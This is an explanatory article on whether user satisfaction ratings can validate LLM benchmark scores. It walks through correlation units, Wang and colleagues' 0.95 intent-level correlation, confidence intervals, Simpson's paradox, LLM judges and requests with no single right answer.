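# Using User Satisfaction Ratings to Validate LLM Benchmark Scores

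## What benchmark scores and satisfaction ratings measure

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes answers to written requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Developers compare models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions marked automatically. A model's result is its benchmark score. Benchmarks are inexpensive to run and anyone can repeat them, but the people who use the models have no part in the marking. A developer who wants a score to count as evidence of everyday usefulness may therefore compare it with users' satisfaction ratings. If models with high scores also get high ratings, the developer takes this as support for the benchmark. The strength of that support depends on what scores and ratings measure, and they measure rather different things.

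### How a benchmark score comes about

In the simplest benchmarks, people write an answer key beforehand, and a program counts how often a model's answers match it. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind, with 230 questions about paracetamol (acetaminophen) and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Two annotators labelled every question YES, NO or AMBIGUOUS according to the dosing limits on the product labels, using AMBIGUOUS when a question left out essential information. For example, the correct answer to "Can I take 1500mg of paracetamol at once?" is NO, because the limit for a single dose is 1,000 mg. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the percentage of questions on which its most common answer matches the key. Eight models scored between 44.8% and 62.2%. A program that always answered NO would have scored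 49.6%.

Many requests, such as one user's request for a nice English name for a cat, have no answer key because nobody can write down the right answer in advance. Developers then often use an LLM judge, a language model that marks other models' answers. For *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) collected real requests, including the one about the cat, from 712 people and had GPT-4 mark ten models' answers to 1,024 of them. For each request, the judge compares the model's answer with a reference answer that GPT-4 wrote earlier and a person checked. It gives a mark from 1 to 10 on each of five criteria, then an overall mark. The instructions set the reference answer's mark at 8. An answer of similar quality gets 7 or 8, an irrelevant or factually wrong one gets 1 or 2, and only a clear improvement on the reference gets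 9 or 10. If the reference offered several names for the cat with a reason for each, a reply with one plain name might get a 5. A model's benchmark score is the average of its overall marks, and the best model in the study, GPT-4o, scored 8.15.

One of the five headings, "User Satisfaction", is easy to misread because no user takes part at this point. GPT-4 estimates whether the answer would meet the user's needs.

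The judge also receives the user's intent, meaning what the user wants from the request, such as a fact, a solved problem, advice or ideas. Some intents lead mostly to requests whose answers can be checked. For example, anyone with the label can check whether 1,500 mg exceeds the limit. Other intents are subjective, meaning that several answers can be right, depending partly on the user's taste or situation, so two users may reasonably disagree about the same answer. Requests for advice, creative ideas and leisure made up about a third of those Wang and colleagues collected.

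### What users report

A satisfaction rating is a user's own report of how satisfied they were, given as stars, a point on a scale, or a thumbs up or down. It can refer to a single answer, a conversation, or months of using a product. A product rating covers the whole experience, including the quality of the answers. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked users of seven chat products how satisfied they were overall with each. The top three, Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, scored 3.80, 3.78 and 3.78 out of 5. The frustrations users reported included message limits and slow replies as well as invented facts. Users who had started with ChatGPT gave it 4.16 on average, while those who came to it after another tool gave it 2.82.

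A preference vote is a person's choice between two answers to the same request. Wang and colleagues also collected votes from five annotators, who compared pairs of answers to 400 requests without knowing which models had written them. For each pair, the annotators chose the better answer, called the two equal, or said they could not tell. With enough votes, one can rank the models, much as chess federations rank players from wins and losses. A vote does not record whether either answer was good, so choosing the less bad of two poor answers leaves the same record as choosing the better of two excellent ones.

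Finally, task success is whether what the user needed got done, according to a check that does not depend on anyone's impression, such as looking for the booking in the airline's database.

These three measures can give different results for the person who wants to take 1,500 mg of paracetamol. Suppose two models correctly answer no, but only one adds that the most one should take at once is 1,000 mg and explains how long to wait before the next dose. Both succeed at the task, and the fuller answer would probably win a vote. But the user, who has a headache and was hoping for a yes, might give either answer two stars out of five. Now suppose a third model approves the dose because it is below the daily maximum of 4,000 mg, a mistake Kousar and colleagues found GPT-4o-mini making about a dose of 2,000 mg. That answer fails the task, but a user who has never heard of a separate single-dose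 limit could reasonably give it five stars.

It is less clear how often satisfaction and task success differ in practice. The most striking figures come from *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study of customer-service agents, which are models that can look up information and make changes in a company's systems. Three annotators read 150 conversations and rated them for satisfaction on a seven-point scale, while automatic checks established whether each customer's task had been completed. The task had failed in 57.5% of the conversations rated 5 or higher and in 57.3% of all 150, so a high rating did not help predict whether the task had succeeded. This result can't safely be generalized to users in general, because a program played the customer and the annotators only read the transcripts. Unlike real customers, they had no chance to discover later that, for example, a refund had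 never arrived.

Accuracy affects how people rate advice they can assess for themselves. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people fifteen invented exchanges with a medical chatbot. Participants' trust was about two points lower, on a seven-point scale, for advice the researchers had classed as inaccurate. Still, 11% to 36% of participants, depending on the exchange, agreed that inaccurate advice was accurate. The difference in ratings was much smaller in *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment with assistants that ask clarifying questions. Participants rated faulty responses 0.35 points less useful than correct ones, and the average rating was about 5.5. People give lower ratings only for the errors they notice, and an error such as a wrong dose is hard to notice without checking the label.

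### What it means to validate a score

Specialists in testing mostly use "validation" to mean showing that a score supports a particular use. The same score may support one use but not another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) draws on the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who argued in 1955 that researchers validate "a principle for making inferences" from a test, not the test itself. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of accuracy in arithmetic, which is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

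Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare such an argument to a bridge with several spans, any one of which can bring down the whole. For a claim about user satisfaction, the argument would have to assume, roughly, that the test questions resemble what users ask, that the marks reflect the quality of the answers, that the people who gave ratings resemble the people the claim is about, and that the ratings respond to what the benchmark's developer cares about.

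The last of these concerns the criterion, the outside measure used to check the score, which here is the satisfaction rating. It has to come from outside because comparing GPT-4's marks with more of GPT-4's marks would mostly show that GPT-4 is consistent. Salaudeen and colleagues list two ways in which an outside criterion can still fail. One is contamination, when something irrelevant affects the criterion, as message limits and slow replies would if the claim were about the quality of answers. The other is deficiency, when the criterion omits something relevant. Satisfaction ratings, for example, do not reflect whether a dose is safe when the user cannot judge that.

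A deficient criterion can make a sound benchmark look faulty or a flawed judge look accurate. A benchmark that correctly penalises approval of 1,500 mg will disagree with the satisfied user. A judge that misses the same errors as users will agree closely with them. Bodhwani and colleagues found something close to this second case. Two LLM judges that could assess only how the conversation read closely reproduced the annotators' satisfaction ratings, but those ratings were unrelated to success. They call such an evaluation "human-validated yet mis-anchored".

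Satisfaction is still a good criterion for the claim that people will like using a product. Slow replies can affect how much people like it, so any effect they have on the ratings isn't contamination.

### Reading a correlation

Comparisons of benchmark scores with user ratings usually report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two sets of measurements rise and fall together. Suppose three models have benchmark scores of 60, 70 and 80, and their users give them average ratings of 3.2, 3.5 and 3.8 stars. The correlation is 1 because each 10-point increase in score comes with the same 0.3-star increase in rating. If the ratings were in the opposite order, it would be −1. A correlation of 0 means that the ratings show no overall tendency to rise or fall as the scores rise. Values in between indicate a tendency with exceptions, which are fewer or smaller the closer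 the value is to 1 or −1. Wang and colleagues report a very high correlation of 0.95 between their scores and users' satisfaction.

If the three ratings were 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 stars instead, the correlation would still be exactly 1, even though users rated every model poorly. Correlation reflects agreement on order and, to some extent, on the relative size of the gaps, but not on level. There are two common versions, and neither would change if every user gave one star less. Pearson's correlation, which Wang and colleagues used, measures how nearly the pairs of numbers fall on a straight line. Spearman's, which Bodhwani and colleagues used, depends only on ranks. For ratings of 3.2, 3.3 and 4.8, Spearman's correlation would be 1 and Pearson's about 0.89, because the order matches perfectly but the gaps are uneven.

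Models often keep the same ranking on a new test even when their scores change. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a benchmark in which models identify what a photograph shows. When other researchers rebuilt it with new photographs, following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The original scores predicted the ranking but understated how often the models would be wrong on the new photographs. Similarly, even if a judge's marks correlate well with users' ratings, an average mark of 8.15 out of 10 does not mean that users are 81.5% satisfied.

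### Three claims that need different evidence

A developer who reports that a benchmark agrees with user satisfaction may mean that the score ranks models as users would, that it shows where models serve users badly, or that it predicts whether a particular answer will satisfy a particular user. People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one may do little to support the others.

Ranking matters to someone choosing between models, and testing it requires scores and ratings for many models. The result also depends on how far apart the models are. Bodhwani and colleagues had an LLM judge rank 25 versions of a customer-service agent and found a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by task success. But when two agents' success rates were within ten percentage points of each other, the judge ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs that were far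 apart. The study used task success rather than satisfaction, but the same problem would arise with either. Including some very weak models makes a high correlation easy to get, while buyers are usually choosing between models of similar quality.

To find out where users are badly served, a development team has to break the score down by kind of request. It also needs to know how satisfied each group of users is, not just how the groups rank, since the worst-served group may still be content. An overall score can hide large differences between kinds of request. Two of the models that Kousar and colleagues tested on medicine doses, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini, had nearly the same accuracy, 53.0% and 54.3%. But Qwen2.5-14B wrongly approved 14.0% of the prohibited doses and GPT-4o-mini 48.2%, so the model with the slightly higher accuracy was far more dangerous to ask. A benchmark can also show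 where users are badly served without ranking models well. For example, a score showing that all models are weak at suggesting films is useful to their developers but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

Prediction for a single person is the hardest of the three. A company might want it to decide, during a conversation, whether to pass a customer to a human employee. Averages hide the difficulty because errors on individual answers largely cancel out across hundreds of them. The judge that ranked agents with a correlation of 0.94 did far less well on single conversations. Given one that had succeeded and one that had failed, it would score the successful one higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. Satisfaction with a subjective request is likely to be even harder to predict,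 because the cat's owner may dislike a name that most other people would have been happy with.

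## Choosing what to compare: intents, models or conversations

Correlating benchmark scores with satisfaction ratings requires pairs of numbers, which can come from models, intents (kinds of request) or conversations. An evaluator can pair each model's score with the average rating from its users, or the average score on each intent with users' average satisfaction with that intent. For single conversations, the evaluator can pair the judge's mark for an answer with the rating from the user who received it. The unit of comparison is the model, intent or conversation that supplies each pair. A developer could describe any of these results as agreement between the benchmark and user satisfaction, but they answer different questions, and the same data can give a correlation of 1 with one unit and −1 with another.

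Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 that compares intents, though readers can easily take it for a comparison between models. They published the study in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Newer models have long since replaced the ten they tested, but the design is still worth working through in detail.

### How Wang and colleagues built their benchmark

In February 2024, Wang and colleagues asked people to each submit five to ten real examples of how they had used an LLM, including the conversation, the service and the intent. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and through posts on X and WeChat. After removing duplicates and poor-quality entries, they had 1,846 cases from 712 people in 23 countries. Of these cases, 1,014 were in English and 832 in Chinese.

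Participants picked the intent from a list of seven. One of these, research use through an API (a connection that lets a program send requests to a model), had only 28 cases and does not appear in the results by intent. The table shows the other six. Its last column averages the scores that Wang and colleagues report for the ten models.

| Intent | Example of a request | Cases reported | Average score, ten models |
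|---|---|---|---|
| Text help | Rephrase a document about a basketball tournament | 124 | 7.49 |
| Professional problems | How long does it take to transfer 13.72 GB at 10 MB/s? | 500 | 7.27 |
| Facts | What is bitcoin? | 573 | 7.24 |
| Advice | What meals can I make with chicken and cabbage? | 269 | 6.94 |
| Creative ideas | A funny birthday message | 193 | 6.78 |
| Leisure | A TV series to watch during meals | 159 | 6.49 |

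The researchers tested the ten models on 1,024 of the cases. Marking against a reference answer fixed at 8 points works well for comparing models, since every model faces the same requests and references. Comparing intents is harder because a mark of 7 means "slightly worse than GPT-4's answer", and GPT-4's leisure and factual answers may not be equally good. GPT-4 also used different criteria for each intent, judging factual answers partly on completeness and leisure answers partly on how entertaining they were. The one-point difference between text help and leisure therefore depends on the marking scheme as well as on the models.

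### What the 0.95 compares

The satisfaction ratings came from 420 participants in the same survey, who rated each intent, not the ten tested models, on a five-point scale. The questionnaire asked for "Your general satisfaction with LLM services across each intent". Someone who used ChatGPT every day and had tried two other services would give one rating for advice, one for leisure and so on, each covering all three services.

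Wang and colleagues averaged these ratings for each intent and did the same with the benchmark scores. If x(m, i) is the score of model m on intent i, and s(i) is the average satisfaction with intent i, they calculated

r = the correlation, over the six intents i, between (1/10) Σₘ x(m, i) and s(i).

The benchmark results can be arranged in a grid with ten rows for the models and six columns for the intents. The formula averages each column, which leaves six numbers. Testing whether users are happier with higher-scoring models would require averaging each row instead and comparing the ten results with ten satisfaction ratings. The survey has no such ratings because its answers are not split by model, so asking more participants the same question could not have shown which model satisfied users most.

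Averaging across the ten models also discards much of what the benchmark measured. The models' overall scores range from 6.29 to 8.15, while the intent averages range only from 6.49 to 7.49. Deepseek-chat came last of the ten, yet its six intent scores correlate at 0.97 with the ten-model averages. If Wang and colleagues had tested Deepseek-chat alone, its scores would still have correlated with satisfaction at more than 0.8. The result depends on a tendency, largely shared by good and bad models, to do worse on subjective intents. The discussion of requests with no single right answer covers the reasons.

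That pattern may account for most of the 0.95 correlation. Participants were less satisfied with the three subjective intents (advice, creative ideas and leisure) than with the three checkable ones, and the models also scored lower on the subjective intents. If every checkable intent had received the same rating, say 4.0, and every subjective intent a lower one, say 3.7, the ratings would still correlate with the benchmark averages at 0.89. The order of the intents within each group adds little to the correlation.

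There are also differences between what users rated and what GPT-4 marked:

- **The services.** About 82% of the conversations that participants reported, in English and Chinese alike, came from ChatGPT. In the benchmark averages, OpenAI's two models count for only a fifth. The two highest-scoring models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, were not yet available when the survey took place.
- **The answers.** GPT-4 marked new answers that the ten models gave to old requests, so a user who was disappointed by a suggested TV series was disappointed by a different answer. Wang and colleagues do list satisfaction with the response among the details they collected for each case. Those ratings would allow a comparison by conversation if GPT-4 also marked the original answers, but the 0.95 does not use them.
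- **The way in.** The researchers reached the models through APIs, while most users typed into a chat service, which may add its own instructions or tools. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared how systems ranked in the two settings on nine benchmarks. The rank correlations averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.07 to 0.96 depending on the benchmark.
- **The languages.** Qwen-max scored 7.88 on the English leisure requests, 6.49 on the Chinese ones and 6.63 on all of them, which is possible only if about nine in ten were Chinese. By the same arithmetic, almost half the requests for text help were in English. Leisure's low average may partly reflect how the models handled Chinese, whereas participants had reported slightly more leisure cases in English than in Chinese.

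The 0.95 figure is still valid evidence that, in early 2024, users were less satisfied with LLM services in general for the kinds of request on which models also scored lower. It does not show that a model with a higher score has more satisfied users.

### How much six points can show

The correlation is less precise than the survey's size may suggest. Although 420 people gave ratings, it is calculated from only six pairs of scores, one for each intent, so a high value can easily arise by chance. If satisfaction were unrelated to benchmark scores, the same three intents would still rank lowest on both measures one time in twenty.

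A confidence interval gives an idea of the uncertainty. The usual method, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, starts by converting the correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.95, Fisher's z is ½ ln 39, or about 1.83. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of pairs, so with six intents it is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 0.70 to 2.96. Converting those limits back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1) gives an interval for r from about 0.60 to 0.99.

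So the data fit a near-perfect relationship, but also one with large exceptions. With ten pairs, the interval for the same correlation would be about 0.80 to 0.99, and with twenty it would be about 0.88 to 0.98. Anyone who mistakenly used the 420 participants as n would get an interval of 0.94 to 0.96 and conclude that large exceptions had been ruled out.

Even the wide interval is probably too narrow. The Fisher method assumes that both sets of numbers are normally distributed and that the pairs are independent, and six related intents are unlikely to fully meet either condition. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested such intervals on automatic scores for text summaries. They calculated a 95% interval from half of the summarizing systems and half of the documents, then calculated the correlation in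 the other half. The interval should have contained that correlation about 95% of the time, but on three datasets it did so 72%, 85% and 87% of the time.

Deutsch and colleagues got better results from bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the data, with repeats allowed, to see how much the correlation changes. Researchers can resample the requests to see how much the result depends on the questions in the test, or resample the systems to see how much it depends on which ones they chose. Their best confidence intervals came from resampling both.

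The same choice arises with intents. A developer who cares only about these six can treat them as fixed and resample the requests and the participants. With 420 participants, the satisfaction averages are probably fairly stable, and the resulting interval could be narrower than 0.60 to 0.99. A developer who wants to claim that scores track satisfaction across kinds of request in general has to treat the six as a sample of all possible kinds. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger user study would make their results more persuasive. More participants would make each of the six averages more precise, but adding more data points would require more intents.

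### What the preference votes add

Wang and colleagues did compare models in a separate check, using their five annotators' votes on 400 pairs of answers. They chose each request and pair of models at random, then used the Bradley–Terry method to turn the votes into a strength for each model. The method chooses strengths so that, as nearly as possible, a model with strength a beats a model with strength b in a/(a + b) of their comparisons. For example, a model with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. The strengths had a correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark scores.

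This fills an important gap in the intent comparison by using pairs from ten models instead of six intents. A correlation of 0.94 would be unlikely if people generally preferred answers from lower-scoring models. The Fisher interval, about 0.76 to 0.99, is still wide but well above zero.

The votes have other limits. An annotator who chooses the better of two birthday messages doesn't have to send one, and may not know whether the recipient would laugh. The annotators also worked from requests in the benchmark itself, so their votes can support GPT-4's marking but can't show whether the requests represent what people ask. Wang and colleagues dropped the 50 pairs, out of 400, for which the annotators said they could not tell which answer was better. That option was meant for questions beyond the annotators' knowledge, so the remaining votes probably under-represent specialist problems, where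 accuracy may matter most.

Each comparison also had few votes. Ten models form 45 pairs, so 350 usable votes come to about eight per pair. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, estimated how many votes a comparison needs, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. For 23 pairs in which one model won at least about 60% of the time, they checked how many votes were needed to identify the winner in 95% of repeated samples. Twenty-five votes were enough for 15 of the pairs, seven pairs needed 50 and one needed 100.

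The Bradley–Terry method partly makes up for this. Each model took part in about 70 usable comparisons on average, and all of them contribute to the estimate of its strength. That is enough to distinguish GPT-4o, which scored 8.15 on the benchmark, from Deepseek-chat, which scored 6.29. It is unlikely to be enough to separate Moonshot, GLM-4 and ERNIE-Bot-4, which scored 7.35, 7.33 and 7.31. There are also too few votes to rank models separately for each intent. If the 400 requests had the same mix as the full test, only about 32 concerned leisure, fewer than one for each pair of models.

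Wang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. GPT-4 may favour answers written in a style like its own. To check for this, they had Claude and Qwen judge answers and write reference answers for 200 cases, and concluded that any such bias did not change the order of the top two models. The test covers only the first turn of a conversation, so a model that asks a sensible question before answering may get a low mark. Most participants came from a recruitment website, so they may not resemble LLM users in general. The researchers also describe satisfaction as only one part of how well a service works, alongside effectiveness, efficiency, ease of use and tolerance of errors.

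### How intents can agree while models disagree

Agreement across intents cannot substitute for agreement across models, as an invented example shows. Models A and B answer requests for facts, writing help and advice. An LLM judge scores the answers out of 10, and each model's own users rate their satisfaction out of 5.

| | Facts | Writing | Advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, benchmark score | 9.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
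| B, benchmark score | 8.6 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| A, satisfaction | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| B, satisfaction | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Following Wang and colleagues' procedure, the developer averages the two models' results for each intent, which gives scores of 8.8, 8.0 and 7.2 and satisfaction ratings of 4.3, 4.0 and 3.7. Each drop of 0.8 in score comes with a drop of 0.3 in satisfaction, so the correlation is exactly 1. Yet on every intent, A scores higher than B but has less satisfied users. A buyer who chose A because of this correlation would get the model that satisfies people less.

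Nothing about the numbers is far-fetched. B might simply reply faster, or its users might expect less of it.

Across all six combinations of model and intent, the correlation is about 0.77, but it is positive only because of differences between intents. It therefore supports the benchmark less than it seems to, even though using all six combinations keeps the models separate and doubles the number of points. The correlation is based on multiplying each combination's difference from the average score by its difference from the average satisfaction, then adding up the six products. Differences between intents contribute 0.96 to the total of 0.84, and differences between models contribute −0.12. The intents dominate because scores differ much more between facts and advice than between A and B.

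The disagreement becomes visible once the developer subtracts each intent's average. For facts, writing and advice alike, A is then 0.2 points above average on score and 0.1 below on satisfaction, and the reverse is true of B. The correlation across the six adjusted combinations is −1. The size of that correlation means little with only two models, since a line always fits two points, but the adjustment does show the direction of the relationship. It takes little work and should be routine whenever a comparison mixes several intents.

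The change from 0.77 to −1 is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group weakens, disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. In *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, Lerman (2017) gives several examples from online behaviour and argues that combined data can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about individuals.

Relying on intent averages to judge models is closer to what researchers call ecological inference, where "ecological" refers to groups. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) traces the problem to a 1950 article by the sociologist William Robinson, who compared immigration and literacy across US states. States with more immigrants had higher literacy rates because immigrants tended to settle where literacy was already high, but immigrants themselves were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. A developer who goes from "intents with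 higher scores have more satisfied users" to "models with higher scores have more satisfied users" makes the same kind of unsupported inference.

The 0.95 alone does not rule out a reversal like the one between A and B. The preference votes make one less likely for the ten models Wang and colleagues tested, at least if people tend to be more satisfied with the answers they would vote for. Ruling it out would require asking each model's users how satisfied they were.

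### What changes at the level of single conversations

Averages usually correlate more strongly than the individual ratings behind them. For example, in *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) collected 776 sets of ratings of voice assistants, each after a conversation of about ten minutes with one of seven models. Participants rated their overall satisfaction and specific qualities, including how well the assistant had understood them. Satisfaction and understanding correlated at 0.67 across the 776 conversations and at 0.95 across the seven models' averages.

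A single rating also reflects how easy the task was and what mood the person was in. Averaging over about 111 conversations per model largely cancels out these differences. That helps someone choosing a model, but someone predicting whether a particular caller is satisfied needs to account for them.

The unit can also change which quality appears to matter most. Across conversations, overall satisfaction was most closely related to how effectively the assistant helped with the task (0.78) and least closely to how natural it sounded (0.63). In the model averages, naturalness (0.97) came out slightly ahead of effectiveness (0.96). A product team that looked only at the averages might focus on making the assistant sound natural, even though effectiveness is more closely tied to satisfaction across conversations. Gan and colleagues use the conversations for this question because seven averages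 that all correlate above 0.94 do little to distinguish the qualities.

Those figures compare ratings with other ratings from the same person. When an automatic score replaces one of them, agreement on single answers can be poor. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026), automatic quality scores for AI overviews, the summaries that some search engines show above their results, generally correlated only weakly with users' reported satisfaction. Averaging tends to improve agreement here too. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and LLM judges rated the same 300 samples of model behaviour. Their ratings of how guarded a model was correlated at 0.60 for single samples and at 0.78 when comparing each model's average across the 25 models.

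Averaging many verdicts does not always make up for a judge's poor agreement with users on single votes. Han and Kim had five LLM judges decide the same 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that users had voted on. They measured agreement on single votes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. All five judges scored low, from 0.05 to 0.30. When the researchers used the verdicts to rank nine models, however, some judges came much closer to the users' ranking than others. Claude Haiku 4.5, with a kappa of 0.27, ordered only two of the 36 pairs of models differently from the users. Claude Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.20 and differed on six pairs, and GPT-6 Luna had 0.05 and differed on 15.

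Averaging removes random disagreements between a judge and users, but if the judge consistently prefers one company's style and users don't, that preference will remain in the average however many conversations it includes. Strong agreement on single conversations would be good evidence of agreement on averages too, but strong agreement on averages is little evidence of agreement on single conversations. If agreement on single conversations is weak, the judge and users may or may not rank the models the same way.

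### Matching the unit to the claim

A workable rule is to compare the things that readers will use the result to choose between or decide about. Under this rule, each of the three claims that developers make for a benchmark requires different data.

**The score ranks models as users would.** The reader is choosing a model, so each pair should match one model's score with the average satisfaction of its users. The users and their requests should be similar for every model, or differences in users and requests will look like differences between models. Gan and colleagues achieved this by assigning each participant a model and a task at random. The sample size for the confidence interval is the number of models, and several of them should be close in quality. Later studies that make this comparison fall under a separate question, whether models that score higher satisfy users more.

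**The score shows where models serve users badly.** Intents or task types are the right unit for testing this claim, because the reader is deciding which kind of request to work on. Wang and colleagues' 0.95 supports the claim for LLM services taken together. A company that wants to improve its own product should use that product's scores and its own users' ratings, because an average over ten models can hide a weakness that only one of them has. Six intents are too few to show much beyond which group does worse. Splitting advice into travel, health and careers would give more data points and show the team more precisely where to look, provided each type has enough ratings for a stable average.

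**The score predicts whether a particular answer will satisfy a particular user.** Testing this claim requires comparing individual conversations, and the score and the rating must refer to the same answer. The developer should calculate the correlation separately for each model and intent. Otherwise a judge that gives every factual answer a 9 and every piece of advice a 7 will appear to predict satisfaction because users tend to be happier with factual answers, even though good and bad advice get the same score. If the company plans to act on the prediction, for example by passing unhappy customers to a member of staff, it should also count how many dissatisfied users it would miss and how many satisfied users it would interrupt at the score where it would step in.

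## Requests with no single right answer

Two users can rate the same birthday message 5 and 2 without either being mistaken. A judge gives the message a single score, which can't match both ratings. How far the ratings can support or undermine that score depends on what makes an answer right for the person who asked.

### What could make an answer right

An answer can be right because of a fact, a requirement the user stated, or the user's taste and circumstances. Whether 1,500 mg of paracetamol exceeds the single-dose limit is a question of fact. If a user asks for a wedding poem of exactly twelve lines, anyone can count the lines, but twelve is right only because the user asked for it. Whether the poem suits the couple depends on things the user knows and may never have written down.

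Most requests mix the three. A pasta recipe must be edible and safe, so one that undercooks the chicken is wrong for everyone. Only some users need it to be vegan, and olives are a matter of taste. A user can therefore judge one part of an answer correctly and another incorrectly. For example, a new vegan who doesn't know that fresh pasta often contains egg might give five stars to a recipe that isn't vegan.

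It helps to classify the possible faults in an answer rather than the whole request. A fault is factual if it would remain no matter who had asked. It concerns a requirement if it would disappear once the user dropped a stated condition. If two people could send the same words and need different answers, taste or circumstances are involved.

Circumstances can also change which facts matter. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, based on Reddit posts. One question was about removing spyware, and most models gave technical instructions without mentioning that suddenly removing it can provoke violence in an abusive relationship. The same instructions might be fine for someone who got the spyware from a dubious download.

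The share of requests with several right answers depends on how such requests are defined. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4. It labelled 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed-ended, so about three quarters allowed more than one good answer. In Wang and colleagues' collection, the subjective intents made up only about a third. The two studies used different samples and different categories. Jiang and colleagues' open-ended requests include explanations of concepts such as inflation, which can be explained well in many ways but can also be explained incorrectly.

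### Two readings of the low scores

Wang and colleagues found lower benchmark scores and lower user satisfaction for advice, creative ideas and leisure than for checkable requests. Models may handle these three kinds of request worse, or the judge and the users may lack a shared standard, so that good answers often both differ from the judge's reference answer and fail to suit the person who asked.

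When a request has no single right answer, both the benchmark score and the average user rating can be lower. A correct answer to a factual question usually resembles the reference answer. A good birthday message may have almost nothing in common with the reference message, so the judge has to decide whether the difference makes it worse. User ratings can fall because people want different things. Suppose half of users want warmth and half want sarcasm, and everyone rates the kind they want 5 and the other kind 3. A model that always writes excellent warm messages will average 4, while a correct answer to a factual question could get 5 from everyone.

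The two readings overlap here, since a model that first asked the user which kind they wanted could have earned the 5.

Jiang and colleagues' data support both readings. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, and the raters often disagreed about the same answer. But the models also showed a real weakness, a lack of variety. When 25 models each answered "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times, most of the 1,250 answers fell into two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. A user who dislikes the river metaphor will probably get another like it after asking again or switching models. Ratings of single answers do not reveal this repetition, because each metaphor may be good by itself.

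The researchers also compared LLM judges' scores with the average human rating. The correlation was lower for answers that raters disagreed about and for answers of similar quality. They conclude that judges are poorly calibrated in these cases, but part of the drop is probably a statistical effect. Restricting the comparison to answers with similar average ratings removes most of the differences a judge could have detected, so the correlation would fall even if the judge were just as accurate.

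Several people need to rate the same answer to show whether low satisfaction comes from poor answers or from users' differing standards. If twenty users all give an answer 2, the model has done badly, but if ten give it 5 and ten give it 1, the users lack a shared standard. Wang and colleagues' satisfaction survey can't separate these cases because it asked about each intent in general. Both causes probably contributed to the low scores.

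The rating form can create apparent disagreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish real differences between raters from lapses of attention and from the effect of a forced choice. If two people both think a joke could reasonably be rated either suitable or unsuitable for a colleague's card, each has to tick one box, and they may tick different ones. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every option they find reasonable. In a test with five LLMs judging whether online comments were toxic, the usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several right ratings.

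### How far the user's verdict counts

A user can be satisfied with a wrong answer to a factual question, but when the request is a matter of taste, the user's judgment is close to being the standard. If a cat's owner dislikes the name Biscuit, no panel of experts can show that they are mistaken. However, the owner's dislike doesn't make Biscuit a bad name for someone else's cat.

Even on matters of taste, a user's rating can be mistaken. Someone who rates a suggested TV series before watching it is predicting how much they will enjoy it, and that prediction is sometimes wrong. They may later rate the series differently from the suggestion, even though their taste hasn't changed.

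Users seem to find some qualities harder to judge than others. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models, and then picked the better one or called a tie on each of several qualities. Participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons on the overall winner, but in 65% on trust, ethics and safety.

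Petrova and colleagues suggest that the 65% may reflect models becoming similarly safe, or people being unable to judge safety from this kind of conversation. They favour a version of the second explanation, since a chat about football or cooking gives a model few chances to behave unethically. The form had no "can't tell" option, so a tie could mean either that the models seemed equally trustworthy or that the participant had no idea. In both cases, the votes are weak evidence for or against a safety benchmark. Overall votes cannot replace them, because most people who cast one had seen no difference in trustworthiness.

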